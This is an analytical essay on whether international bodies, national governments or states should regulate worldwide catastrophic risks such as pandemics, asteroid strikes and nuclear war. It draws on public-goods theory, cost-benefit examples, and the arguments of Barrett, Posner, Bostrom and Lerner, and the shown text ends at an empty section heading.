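# Who Should Regulate Global Catastrophic Risks: States, Nations or International Bodies

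## What a worldwide tail risk is and why no government is its obvious regulator

A global catastrophic risk is a possible event that would severely harm people across most of the world. Standard examples are severe pandemics, nuclear war, a large asteroid impact and the loss of the ozone layer, and recent writers add engineered pathogens and advanced artificial intelligence. Each government has its own territory and budget and is responsible for only a fraction of the people in danger, so none would bear the whole loss if the event happened or gain the whole benefit of preventing it. Scholars and officials disagree about which level of government should act, and which should act first. Some favor international bodies, some national governments, and some states and cities, while others would divide the work among several levels.

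At present, nobody is responsible for regulating worldwide tail risks as a whole. Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review for the United Nations disaster-risk office, found that governments and treaties deal with these dangers one hazard at a time, often without means of enforcement. In practice, most of the responsibility lies with national states, through measures such as pandemic plans. Sundaram and Mani think it is almost impossible to say with certainty who has the duty to act on a global disaster.

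### Basic terms

Definitions of a global catastrophe differ mainly in the number of deaths they require. The most common one sets the threshold at ten million deaths or ten trillion dollars of damage; others set it at 10% or 25% of humanity. The threshold determines which past events count. Covid-19 killed between 7 and 20 million people, so it reaches ten million deaths only on the higher estimates and falls far short of 10% of humanity. The 1918 influenza killed 100 million people at the highest estimate, about 5.4% of those then alive. Sundaram and Mani count the fourteenth-century Black Death among the few events that qualify. The exact threshold matters little for the question of who should act, because a pandemic that kills 3% of every population raises that question as surely as one that kills 12%.

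A tail risk is an outcome with a low probability and extreme harm, named for the thin end, or tail, of a graph that plots outcomes against their probability. An asteroid strike, for example, is very unlikely in any given year but might be catastrophic. Analysts multiply the harm by its probability to get the expected harm, which is the average loss over very many years. Officials sometimes round small risks down to zero instead. *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) points out that the US Supreme Court has in some circumstances let federal agencies do this with small and uncertain risks of disaster.

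An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the group that makes the decision. Factory smoke that drifts over the next town is one. So is the danger to other countries from a laboratory that works on a deadly virus with its own government's approval. If the virus escaped from an American laboratory and spread evenly around the world, about 96% of the victims would be people outside the United States who had no say in the decision.

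A global public good is a benefit that every country enjoys whether or not it contributed. The ozone layer protects one person from ultraviolet light without reducing the protection for anyone else, and nobody can withhold it from a country that refused to help preserve it. The lawyer Daniel Bodansky called global public goods "externalities writ large" in *What's in a Concept?*.

Free riding means enjoying a shared benefit while leaving others to pay for it. A national army protects citizens who evade tax as well as those who pay. States solve this problem by making taxes compulsory and prosecuting people who refuse to pay. The economist Scott Barrett, in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), stressed that no institution has the same power over countries. The United Nations cannot tax, and a state that dislikes a treaty can stay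 out of it.

### Regulating others and supplying protection

A government can reduce a worldwide risk by regulating others or by supplying protection itself. It regulates when it bans a dangerous chemical, because it orders the firms under its authority to stop making or selling it. If it instead pays astronomers to look for asteroids with telescopes, it supplies protection without ordering anyone to do anything.

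Who should impose a ban depends largely on who has power over the people creating the risk. A national ban applies only within the country's borders and can partly defeat its own purpose. Barrett explained that a country that restricts pollution raises its own industry's costs, so some production moves to countries without the restriction. Economists call this leakage. A ban also burdens people who may never have agreed to it.

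A telescope survey requires money, skill and a reason to spend, but no authority over anyone. It also causes no leakage, because a survey in one country does not increase the number of asteroids that hit another.

Some measures combine regulation and supply. Shulman and Thornley (2023), in *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, discussed a Nucleic Acid Observatory, a network that would test waterways and wastewater for genetic traces of new pathogens. A government can build one at home, but it needs other governments' permission to sample water abroad, and Shulman and Thornley note that it might have to pay for that.

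### Barrett's five types of global public good

Different kinds of protection require very different numbers of governments. Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* (2007) sorts global public goods into five types by what their supply depends on. The table below condenses his classification. AI Impacts (2016), a research group that studies the future of artificial intelligence, reproduced the classification in full.

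| Type | What supply depends on | Example | How many governments must act | Is enforcement hard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | The one best attempt | Deflecting an asteroid | One capable government, or a small group | Not normally |
| Weakest link | The country that does least | Eradicating a disease | All of them | Usually |
| Aggregate effort | The sum of all countries' efforts | Cutting greenhouse gas emissions | Enough to cover most of the total | Yes |
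| Mutual restraint | Countries not doing something | Not using nuclear weapons | Every government able to do it | Yes |
| Coordination | Countries doing the same thing | Common technical standards | Enough to pass a threshold | No |

The easiest case, at least in theory, is a risk that one country can remove through a single best effort. A commentary in Resources, the magazine of Resources for the Future, imagined that an asteroid was certain to hit the Earth in 25 years. One country would have reason to pay for deflecting it even if nobody else contributed, because it would be saving itself. Similarly, Americans developed the polio vaccines for Americans, with money from an American charity, and the rest of the world then used them. Anomaly (2009), in a review of *Why Cooperate?*, objected that countries will still tend to undersupply such goods, because the leaders of each capable country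 would rather another capable country paid. The asteroid example avoids this objection only because the disaster is certain. If the chance were one in 100,000, each government would have much more room to wait for another to act.

Disease eradication is the clearest weakest-link good, since a virus that survives in one country can return to all the others. Money was not the main obstacle to eradicating smallpox. By the estimates Barrett used, eradication was worth about 1.35 billion dollars a year to the world and 150 million a year to the United States alone. All the international aid for the campaign came to about 98 million, less than one year of the American benefit. Yet no American payment could have removed the virus from a country that took no part. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and according to the commentary in Resources, the world probably could not repeat the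 feat now, given that the Somali government fell in 1991.

Countries may also fail at a weakest-link task when every one of them would gain from success. *The Corona-Pandemic* (Caparrós and Finus, 2020) describes laboratory experiments on a game of this form. Each player picks a number from 1 to 7, representing effort, and the lowest number in the group limits everybody's payoff. If all choose 7, each earns 130. A player who chooses 7 while somebody else chooses 1 earns only 10. A player who chooses 1 earns 70 whatever the others do. In the experiments the average choice fell toward values below 2 as the rounds went on, even though nobody gains by choosing a lower number once the whole group has settled on 7. Caparrós and Finus attribute this to mistakes. One careless player ruins the result for everyone who tried hard, so choosing a low number is rational. Health ministries, unlike the players,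 can sign treaties and send each other money, and Caparrós and Finus expect both to help.

When the outcome depends on aggregate effort, no single country is indispensable, and usually none is sufficient. If Monaco did nothing about its emissions, the climate would hardly change. Most governments have some reason to act alone, because the first cuts cost almost nothing and their own country gets some of the benefit. But each will stop once the next cut would cost more than its own people gain, long before the cost exceeds the gain to the world. Other governments may then do less, because part of the work is already done. Protecting the ozone layer also depends on aggregate effort, but several governments found large cuts worthwhile for their own countries alone.

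Mutual restraint costs no money, but each country gives up a possible advantage, and a single defector can end the arrangement. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, for example, and every country benefits. As a technology becomes cheaper and more governments can use it, more of them must hold back. Biology is moving in that direction. By 2017 a small gene cost between 100 and 300 dollars by mail order, according to Johnson (2024) in *For the Good of the Globe*.

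Coordination is the least demanding type. Sweden switched to driving on the right in 1967 to match its neighbors, and nobody had to force it. Once enough countries share a standard, the rest have their own reasons to adopt it.

One risk may call for several measures, each of a different type. Johnson treats checks on mail-order DNA, which guard against an engineered pandemic, as a weakest link, because a terrorist could place the order in the one country that does not check. New antibiotics are closer to a single best effort, and it may be best to pool the money in the country with the best chance of finding them. The question of who should regulate pandemics is therefore too broad to have one answer. This mix of types also distorts spending. A country cannot rely on others to stop a bioterrorist, so Barrett expects it to spend too little on prevention and more on vaccine stockpiles for its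 own people.

### When one government gains by acting alone

Barrett gave a short condition for unilateral action, meaning action by one government without waiting for an agreement with others. Let C be the cost of a measure and B₁ the benefit to the country that gains most from it. If B₁ is larger than C, that country has reason to pay the whole bill. If C is larger than B₁ but smaller than the benefits of all countries together, the measure is worth having and no single government will buy it. A country's benefit is its share of the worldwide benefit, so a government gains by acting alone when

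share of benefit × worldwide benefit > cost.

Suppose a measure costs 1 billion dollars a year and cuts the yearly chance of a catastrophe that would kill one billion people by 1 in 100,000. It would save an expected 10,000 lives a year. Regulators price such small reductions in risk using the value of a statistical life, which they infer from what people pay to avoid danger. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was 11.8 million dollars. At a round 10 million dollars per life, the measure is worth 100 billion dollars a year to the world. If everyone faces the same danger, each place's share of the benefit is its share of the world's population.

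| | Share of world population | Expected lives saved per year | Benefit per year | Result of paying the full cost alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 100% | 10,000 | $100 billion | gain of $99 billion |
| United States | 4.1% | 410 | $4.1 billion | gain of $3.1 billion |
| California | 0.48% | 48 | $0.48 billion | loss of $0.52 billion |

The measure's benefit to humanity is a hundred times its cost, so a government gains by paying for it alone only if it represents more than 1% of the world's population, or a little over 80 million people. The United States is above that threshold, but California is not. If the measure cost 10 billion dollars, the world would still get back ten dollars for each dollar spent, but the American government would lose by paying for it alone.

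The example simplifies by using one value of life everywhere, so population alone would give India more than four times the American incentive. In practice, people in rich countries pay more to avoid danger, and their governments use higher figures. In a 2005 review of Richard Posner's book *Catastrophe*, the law professor Jonathan Wiener put the American figure at about 7 million dollars and the world average at perhaps 1.5 million. With those values, the worldwide benefit falls to 15 billion dollars while the American benefit is still about 2.9 billion, so the American share rises from 4% to about 19%. California would gain 0.34 billion and would still lose by acting alone. Posner himself used only 50,000 dollars a life for very unlikely disasters, arguing that people pay almost nothing to avoid them. At that value, the measure would be worth 0.5 billion dollars to the whole world, which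 is less than it costs. Wiener noted that Posner recognized that economic theory does not support so low a figure, since the value of a statistical life barely changes as a small risk gets smaller. Posner used it to show that his case for precautions held even at a very low value.

The example also assumes that all the costs fall within the state. That is true of a telescope survey, but firms facing an industry rule pass costs on to customers and shareholders elsewhere. If Californians bore less than 48% of the $1 billion, the state would come out ahead by acting alone, partly because outsiders were paying. That cost to outsiders is itself an externality, and it could tempt a state into rules that cost more than they are worth.

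The example also assumes that the measure works in full when only one government adopts it. For a weakest-link good, acting alone may bring no benefit. Leakage reduces the benefit in proportion, but in this example the United States would still gain until leakage cancelled about three quarters of the effect.

Shulman and Thornley did the same kind of calculation for actual policies, counting only American lives. They propose a ten-year package against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that would cost less than 400 billion dollars. They estimate that it would lower the chance of a catastrophe killing at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points over the decade. That would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation, worth 646 billion dollars after they discount heavily for delay. By these estimates, the United States should buy the package even if it considers only its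 own citizens. A measure with the same effect that cost 1 trillion dollars would be too expensive for the United States alone, but still worth buying for a group of countries that split the bill.

The weak point in the argument is the estimated 0.1-point reduction. There is no record of such catastrophes from which to estimate it, and Shulman and Thornley defend it as a modest guess. If the true reduction were below about 0.06 points, the package would fail the same cost-benefit test, though their other assumptions tend to understate the case for it.

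### Wiener's tragedy of the uncommons

If Shulman and Thornley are even roughly right, the United States is passing up protection whose domestic benefits alone would exceed its cost, and free riding cannot explain why. Wiener (2016) offered a different explanation in *The tragedy of the uncommons*, a title that plays on the "tragedy of the commons".

In the ordinary tragedy of the commons, many people share a resource such as a fishery. Each gains by taking more, and together they ruin it. But the loss is usually gradual and visible. Catches shrink and prices rise, so the fishers or their government often learn from it and respond with quotas, licenses or local custom. Wiener's 2005 review cites many such recoveries, including the US Clean Air Act and the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-destroying chemicals.

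A rare catastrophe may give no gradual warning, and it may leave nobody a chance to do better next time. Wiener traces the neglect of such risks to three main causes. The first, which he calls the unavailability heuristic, is that people judge how likely an event is by how easily examples come to mind, and they have no examples of an event that nobody has lived through. The second is mass numbing, in which people's concern does not grow in proportion to the number of deaths. The third is underdeterrence, the weakness of punishment after the fact. The threat of a lawsuit means little to a firm if the disaster would bankrupt it many times over or destroy the courts as well. One result is that experts worry more than the public about these risks, the reverse of the usual pattern.

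Politicians have little reason to correct the error. Voters do not reward a leader for spending money today to prevent a disaster fifty years away, as Phillips-Robins observed, so a rational leader leaves the problem to a successor. This neglect would persist even if one country occupied the whole planet and had no others to free ride on.

The psychological half of this account is open to dispute. Wiener acknowledged in 2005 that other researchers, including Paul Slovic, had found that people overstate rare risks they dread. Both findings may be right, since some rare events, such as terrorist attacks, are familiar from the news, while others, such as asteroid strikes, are not. Covid-19 is harder for Wiener to explain. Hundreds of millions of people had just lived through a pandemic, yet Shulman and Thornley reported in 2023 that American funding to prevent the next one had not increased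 much. Inexperience cannot fully explain this, and the lack of political reward looks like the more important cause.

Wiener considers the inability to learn from experience, rather than uncertainty itself, the best argument for acting before the evidence is in. He also warns that a precaution can create a rare catastrophic risk of its own. For example, an attempt to deflect an asteroid might break it into several pieces that are more likely to hit.

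Free riding and neglect have different implications for which level of government should regulate. A larger jurisdiction receives a larger share of the benefit, so moving authority upward weakens the motive to free ride, and a world authority would receive all of the benefit. But a world authority would not fix neglect, because its voters and officials would have no more experience of an asteroid strike than Californians have. Having many governments may even help against neglect, since one government with an unusually alarmed public or minister is enough to make a start.

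## The case for international authority

The case for a world authority draws on a debate about pollution inside the United States. In 1996 the law professors Henry Butler and Jonathan Macey set out the matching principle, which holds that the regulating authority should cover the same area as the harm it regulates. A town should set the limit on factory noise that bothers only that town, while the national government should set the limit on smoke that drifts over several states. An authority that is too small ignores the people downwind, and one that is too large imposes a single rule on places with different needs.

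In Resources, the economist Wallace Oates gave an example of how regulating at too large a scale can waste money. In 2000 the US Environmental Protection Agency moved to cut the arsenic allowed in drinking water by 80% nationwide, which it expected to save 20 to 30 lives a year. Meeting the standard would cost a New York City household less than a dollar a year, but a household in a very small rural water district more than 300 dollars. Oates thought the rule might make sense for the large districts but wasted money in the small ones.

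Butler and Macey also used the principle partly to argue that Washington controlled too much, as did the law professor Richard Revesz. In *Federalism and Environmental Regulation*, Revesz (2000) rejected the popular argument that states left to themselves would weaken their standards to attract business, a "race to the bottom". Oates rejected it too, citing three studies of the 1980s, when the Reagan administration handed many environmental tasks back to the states. None found that standards fell. These writers considered harm that crosses borders a much better reason for a higher authority than competition between states.

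A worldwide tail risk crosses every border. Oates himself wrote that carbon dioxide calls for "a national (or, really, a global) program". By the same reasoning, if a virus from one laboratory could kill people in every country, only a worldwide authority would match the harm. But this goes beyond the American debate, whose participants were choosing between governments that already had courts, taxes and police. The matching principle can identify the right size for an authority but doesn't show that anyone can create it, and Revesz held that central intervention must be assessed differently among nations than within a federation. The matching principle also applies more to bans than to telescope surveys.

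### Why governments may choose too little protection

The prisoner's dilemma, a model from game theory, is the standard explanation of why separate governments do less than the harm warrants. Suppose two countries face the same danger. Each can adopt a safety measure that costs it 6 billion dollars and benefits both countries by 4 billion each. The table shows each country's net gain in billions, with country A's first.

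| | B protects | B does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **A protects** | 2, 2 | −2, 4 |
| **A does nothing** | 4, −2 | 0, 0 |

If government B protects, government A gets 2 by protecting and 4 by doing nothing. If B does nothing, A loses 2 by protecting and gets 0 by doing nothing. A therefore does better by doing nothing whatever B chooses, and the same is true for B. So two governments that act rationally and judge the danger correctly both end up with 0, although both could have had 2.

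A binding treaty can change which choice is best for each country. If a court fines countries 3 billion for doing nothing, A gains 2 billion by protecting and 1 billion by doing nothing when B protects. When B does nothing, A loses 2 billion by protecting and 3 billion by doing nothing. Protecting is then better whatever B does, and the same is true for any fine above 2 billion. A reward of 3 billion for protecting would work equally well, but somebody has to pay it, and each government would prefer that the other did.

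Barrett (2000), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, pointed out that an outside enforcer can sustain cooperation even in a game played only once, but the International Court of Justice can only put pressure on states. The more ambitious supporters of international authority want to create an enforcer that can compel states to comply.

### Posner's proposed agencies

Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, was an unexpected supporter of international authority because he helped found the law-and-economics movement, which has often warned against regulation. His book *Catastrophe* (2004) dealt with four main dangers: asteroid impacts, a particle-accelerator accident that destroys the Earth, abrupt climate change and bioterrorism. Wiener's 2005 review lists an international environmental agency and an international bioweapons agency among Posner's proposals. Parson's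 *The Big One* (2007) describes these as powerful new organizations that would monitor and enforce environmental agreements, and coordinate investigations and enforcement against possible bioterrorists.

Posner proposed international agencies for only some risks, namely emissions and engineered diseases, which can originate in almost any country. At the national level, according to a hostile review in the libertarian Mises Daily, he wanted more money for NASA to deal with asteroids and a federal agency to weigh the costs and benefits of risky experiments.

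Posner compared what governments spent with what they stood to lose and argued that they were doing too little. He estimated that the worst bioterrorist attack would kill 100 million Americans and that the total loss, including wider damage, would be about $1 quadrillion (a thousand trillion). The United States was spending about $2 billion a year on prevention, which would roughly equal the expected annual loss if the yearly chance of such an attack were two in a million. Parson guessed that the true chance was between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, so he agreed that the country should do more. But he objected that the comparison doesn't show what to do or how much, since even a huge risk doesn't justify spending if no measure can reduce it.

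The calculation also counts only American deaths, so it gives Washington a reason to spend more whatever other countries do, but it does not settle who should act. The case for an international agency depends on where an attack might begin. In 2007, by Parson's account, dozens of countries had suitable laboratories and about ten had known or suspected biological weapons programs. American law could not regulate laboratories or weapons programs in other countries.

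### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a more general argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. Nuclear weapons were gray because a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom thinks many cities would have been destroyed if a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough.

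His argument has three main premises:

1. If technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely under present conditions. Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.
2. Under present conditions, states cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from committing a crime that almost everyone condemns. There is also no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security is at stake. People and governments have very different motives, and a few people would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.
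3. Stopping all technological development is unrealistic, and changing people's motives would not be enough.

Bostrom concludes that a general ability to survive a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, would require far stronger preventive policing within states and far stronger global governance. He considers it an open question whether such a technology can be invented, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it can't.

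Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million, or more than 8,000 in a world of eight billion, would commit mass destruction and could not be deterred. Halving their number by changing people's motives might reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows whether disaster would take thousands of attackers or just one.

National policing would not be enough either. If a single attacker could start a pandemic that killed billions, one state that refused to monitor its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, would leave everyone exposed. In other cases, the states themselves are the danger. A weapon that gave a decisive advantage to whoever struck first would put rival governments in a prisoner's dilemma with far higher stakes than the one above. A world authority could ban the weapon and send inspectors.

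Bostrom argues against waiting for the black ball to appear before building anything so drastic. He says that both superpowers accepted that the nuclear danger was real, yet achieved only limited disarmament over several decades. Negotiations can last for years, while a published laboratory result might leave only days or hours to act.

Bostrom also sees serious costs. If a harmful ideology or interest group captured a world government, there might be no rival state left to show a better way, and political progress could end. A world government would be further from ordinary people than national governments are, so some might consider it less legitimate, and its officials might drift away from the public interest. Surveillance could help despots suppress rebellion. Bostrom gives no overall verdict on whether the benefits outweigh these dangers. The capture of a world government would itself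 be a global catastrophe, so its probability should be weighed against that of the black ball, and there is little evidence for estimating either.

His argument also supports international institutions less than it first appears to. He accepts that, under the hypothesis, one superpower dominant enough to impose emergency measures on everyone else would in theory be sufficient. He defends a power with worldwide reach, and a treaty organization is only one way to get it.

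### What officials think

Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed 16 people from late 2019 through 2020 for *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*. All of them worked on the governance of artificial intelligence or biotechnology. Some were civil servants in the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission, and others worked for civil society groups or private firms.

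The interviewees' comments on existing arrangements mostly support Posner and Bostrom's diagnosis. Interviewees widely doubted that current governance could cope with a catastrophe. Early in 2020, a UN policy lead on health security said of pandemics, "if a crisis hits tomorrow, it's too late". The director of a nongovernmental organization described the leakage problem, observing that strict rules in one country might encourage businesses to go elsewhere.

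The interviewees were much less enthusiastic about a grand international remedy. The same health official expected governments to put their own citizens first in a crisis, whatever agreements they had signed, because voters would punish them otherwise. An interviewee with long UN experience complained that member states tightly control mandates and money. Several distrusted systems designed from the top down. The health official said of bureaucratic politics that "no matter what lovely system you want to create, it doesn't work". Many saw more promise in professional standards, codes of conduct, research funding and investors' decisions.

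Sixteen people recruited through trusted contacts cannot represent officials in general, and Nathan and Hyams do not claim that they do. Not all of the sixteen worked directly on catastrophic threats. Their doubts are evidence about present politics and do not prove that stronger institutions are impossible. The International Health Regulations already bind states to report dangerous outbreaks, which the health official explained by saying that an initiative tends to keep going once it has money and momentum.

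### Treaties without an enforcer

Opponents of international authority can accept the matching principle and still call it useless in practice. Treaties are slow, states can refuse to join, and no world enforcer punishes those that leave. The usual example is the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which divided greenhouse gas cuts among rich countries. Caparrós and Finus observe that theory and experiments had predicted this approach would not be effective, and that the world took almost 20 years to realize it.

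Barrett blames the design of the Kyoto treaty. Its negotiators concentrated on targets and timetables and gave little thought to what would make countries join and stay. He argues that they should have begun by asking what kind of agreement could be enforced. Since participation is voluntary, a treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* describes the simplest mechanism. Members do more when a country joins and less when one leaves, so a country that leaves loses some of the others' effort.

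In the two-country example above, this mechanism is enough. Each country promises to protect only while the other does, so leaving would reduce a country's gain from 2 billion to 0. With more countries, the mechanism fails. Suppose there are ten, and each country's measure still costs it 6 billion and gives every country 4 billion. If all ten protect, each gains 34 billion. But a country that leaves saves 6 billion and loses only the 4 billion from its own measure. The other nine cannot credibly threaten to stop protecting in response, because together they still gain 36 billion from each measure that costs 6 billion. The same reasoning applies at nine members, then eight, and so on. The treaty is stable only at two members, where one departure would end it. Those two gain 2 billion each, while the eight outsiders gain 8 billion each without paying anything.

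Repeated dealings do not necessarily make the larger treaty work. According to well-known results in game theory, patient players who keep meeting can sustain cooperation by threatening to punish anyone who cheats. Barrett objects that governments can renegotiate, and after a defection they may prefer a new deal to a punishment that also hurts them. If they can renegotiate, three or more countries may be unable to cooperate fully.

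He therefore looks to penalties that members would actually carry out, such as trade restrictions. Suppose each member's restrictions cost an outsider 0.5, while staying out still saves a country 2. Once five countries have joined, an outsider loses 2.5, so it does better to join, and the treaty can grow to include all ten. After that, nobody has to impose the penalty. Joining is now a coordination problem, like driving on the right. The Montreal Protocol on ozone contained a threat of this kind.

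The example leaves out what trade restrictions cost the members that impose them, which Barrett sees as limiting his remedy. In the ozone case, the threat was credible mainly because members feared that production would move to countries outside the treaty, so restricting trade also protected their own efforts. Making almost any product emits greenhouse gases, so a similar penalty would have to cover most of world trade. Barrett also found that cooperation is often hardest where it would bring the largest gains, because deterring free riders requires stiff penalties that members may not want to impose. Even universal membership doesn't show that a treaty achieves much, since every country may have joined because it requires little.

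Payments can achieve some of what penalties cannot. *Can Economic Analysis Contribute to Disease Elimination and Eradication?* describes a case in which the last infected country has no reason of its own to eliminate a disease, although the world would gain if it did. The other countries then need to offer an incentive to only one government. General preparedness is harder because many governments have to keep paying for years. *Free Riding in Healthcare Through a Game-Theoretic Lens* concludes that side payments and treaty commitments are credible only with monitoring, transparency and terms that are seen as fair. These conditions also apply to the World Health Organization's Pandemic Agreement.

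Monitoring is the greatest obstacle to controlling the risks that worry Bostrom most. Customs officers can inspect a shipment of chemicals, but trade penalties cannot deter a weapons program that nobody has detected. Partial membership also achieves less than it does in a climate treaty, because one country's failure to contain an engineered virus can expose all the others. A world body with the right to inspect any laboratory would help, but states would first have to agree to create it, and governments with something to hide would have the strongest reason to refuse.

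## The case for national governments

National governments already have the courts, taxes, police and armies that a world authority would lack. Their supporters argue that they will handle worldwide dangers better than international bodies can, and also better than their own states or provinces can. The grounds for these two claims differ and partly conflict, because an argument for spreading power among many nations can also support spreading it among a nation's own states.

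### Lerner's case against global governance

The law professor Craig Lerner (2018), in *The Tower of Babel Revisited*, defended nations against international bodies at length. In the Bible story, God stops people from building a tower to heaven by making them speak different languages, and Lerner suggests the division did them good. He thinks the step from "global threats" to "global solutions" rests on little more than similar wording. His arguments are stronger for some types of global public good than for others, so Barrett's classification helps to test them.

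Lerner first argues that countries will not agree on a common remedy because they don't face a common danger. He doubts that people in the Siberian city of Yakutsk, where the average January temperature is −38°C, see global warming as urgent. A modest asteroid would hurt some countries far more than others. A nearby exploding star would threaten everyone alike, but nobody can prevent one. Countries that expect military or commercial gains from risky research will refuse to give up control of it, and small groups can do some of the work cheaply and unnoticed. Thierer (2023), in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, likewise expects a global AI regulator to fail, since many nations would never hold back while their adversaries advance.

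These are good reasons to expect weak treaties, but much weaker reasons to expect nations to succeed separately. Single-best-effort goods need no treaty. For mutual restraint and weakest-link goods, the conflicts of interest that block a treaty also block voluntary national action. A country that expects to gain from warming will not sign a strict agreement or cut its emissions voluntarily.

Lerner is also inconsistent about voluntary codes. He doubts that scientists would give up pioneering experiments without a government ban, given the rewards. Yet he later recommends that computer scientists adopt voluntary guidelines like those that biologists wrote for gene-splicing at Asilomar, California, in 1975. He argues that they would want to ward off harsher regulation, but they would have that motive only if some government could credibly threaten it.

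His next worry is groupthink. Superiors tend to reward analysts for agreeing with them, so a large institution settles on one view and stops hearing dissenters. Israel failed to foresee the attack of 1973 although enemy tanks were gathering at its borders. A CIA analyst listed the Soviet Union's fatal weaknesses in 1983, and few colleagues agreed. If a single world body made such a mistake, every country would share it. But these mistakes happened inside national agencies, so they count against relying on any single body, including a national one. Groupthink also matters more when judging an uncertain danger than when applying a known remedy, such as the smallpox vaccine.

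Lerner also argues, following the legal scholar John McGinnis, that decentralization produces evidence about which rules work, because governments try different ones. This argument is strong when results come quickly and failures stay within one country, but neither is true of a worldwide tail risk. Suppose lax laboratory rules give one country a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of starting a pandemic, and strict rules give another a 1-in-2,000 chance. After twenty years, the lax country has a 98% chance of having started no pandemic, and the strict one 99%. Their records would very probably be identical, and if the lax country did start a pandemic, the strict one would suffer too. Comparing countries can still reveal the costs of the rules, and perhaps the rate of minor accidents. Lerner concedes that in an apocalyptic health crisis, a decisive cure would most likely come from centralized government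 planning.

Lerner's most precise argument is about redundancy. If ten separate teams each have a 10% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. He thinks the same people working as one group would do considerably worse. The argument applies to problems such as developing a new vaccine or planning how to deflect an asteroid, where one success is enough for everyone.

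The same arithmetic is discouraging for a weakest-link good. If each of 195 countries has a 99% chance of containing a dangerous virus, the chance that all of them contain it is 0.99¹⁹⁵, or about 14%. For a 90% chance overall, each country would have to be about 99.95% reliable. Every additional independent actor could also fail, and raising the standard of the worst country does more good than adding another excellent one. Anomaly noted that weakest-link goods give each nation a reason to help keep all the others stable.

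Redundancy also requires that the teams don't all fail for the same reason. Lerner's example is the space shuttle Challenger, whose booster rockets had several seals, all vulnerable to the same freezing weather. He concludes that backup teams should come from different cultures and hold different assumptions. That favors separate nations over separate offices of one agency, as long as the nations don't copy each other.

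Lerner argues that national governments act more decisively because their officials are accountable. Voters know who belongs to a nation and how it counts votes, whereas "global democratic governance" leaves both unclear. His main example is the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the atomic bomb in the Second World War. He adds that NASA, which Congress funds and oversees, has done most of the work of finding dangerous asteroids. But the government kept the Manhattan Project secret from voters, so it is better evidence that a national chain of command can move fast than that accountability makes governments decisive. Accountability to voters is also less useful when the harm falls abroad, because the victims cannot vote the officials out, and it does not help in countries without free elections.

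Lerner also values competition for glory. When President Kennedy said in 1962 that "we choose to go to the moon", he meant Americans, and Lerner doubts that an appeal to mankind would have got them there. This partly answers Anomaly's objection that each capable country will wait for another to supply a single-best-effort good. The country that supplies it shares the protection with everyone but keeps the prestige, so it has more to gain from acting. However, rivalry makes mutual restraint harder. The race to build the atomic bomb before the Nazis produced one of the standard examples of a global catastrophic risk, and the Soviet-American rivalry behind the moon landing also led both countries to build up their nuclear arsenals.

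Lerner's last concern is that a world government, made powerful by modern technology, could become ruthless in pursuit of a noble mission. He warns against overstating this danger but, like Bostrom, thinks it should be weighed. The argument is strong against a world government but weak against a treaty body that can only inspect laboratories. Lerner also says that nobody could expect a global institution to act decisively. An institution can hardly be both too weak to act and strong enough to tyrannize, but he could reply that a weak one would be useless and a strong one dangerous.

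### Olson's privileged group

Apart from glory, Lerner says little about why one nation would pay for a benefit that the whole world shares. The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that at least one member of a group may gain enough from a shared good to pay for all of it alone. He called such a group "privileged." Barrett's condition for unilateral action is the same.

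In the dictionary article *collective action*, Olson (2008) explained that the group member that most wants a shared good buys as much of it as suits that member. Everyone else then has that amount for free and may have no reason to buy more. He called this the "exploitation of the great by the small".

Suppose protection against some danger comes in units that cost $1 billion each. One country receives 30% of the worldwide benefit and a smaller one receives 10%. The table gives the added benefit of each unit in billions of dollars.

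| Unit | World | Large country (30%) | Small country (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 20 | 6 | 2 |
| 2nd | 8 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| 3rd | 4 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| 4th | 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 5th | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.08 |

The large country buys three units. The small country would have bought one if it were alone, but it already benefits from those three and buys none. A fourth unit would be worth 2 billion to the world and cost 1 billion, yet neither country will buy it. A privileged group therefore gets some protection without a treaty, but less than would be best for the group.

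*An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) applied this reasoning to nations and compared it with NATO figures for 1964. The United States spent 9.0% of its national product on defense and Luxembourg 1.7%. The United States had about 60% of the members' combined product and paid about 71% of their military spending. The fit was loose, since Portugal, the second-smallest economy, spent 7.7%. The American budget also paid for forces with purposes outside Europe. Olson and Zeckhauser expected free riding to fade when countries are very frightened, and pointed out that Britain kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 as American strength grew. Governments are rarely that frightened of an asteroid or an unknown virus in advance.

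Political scientists developed a related theory that international cooperation depends on one dominant state. *The limits of hegemonic stability theory* (Snidal, 1985) distinguished a benevolent version from a coercive one. Olson's privileged group fits the benevolent version, since its largest member supplies a good without compelling anyone. To close a dangerous laboratory abroad, a dominant state would have to use coercion.

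### When the harm falls abroad

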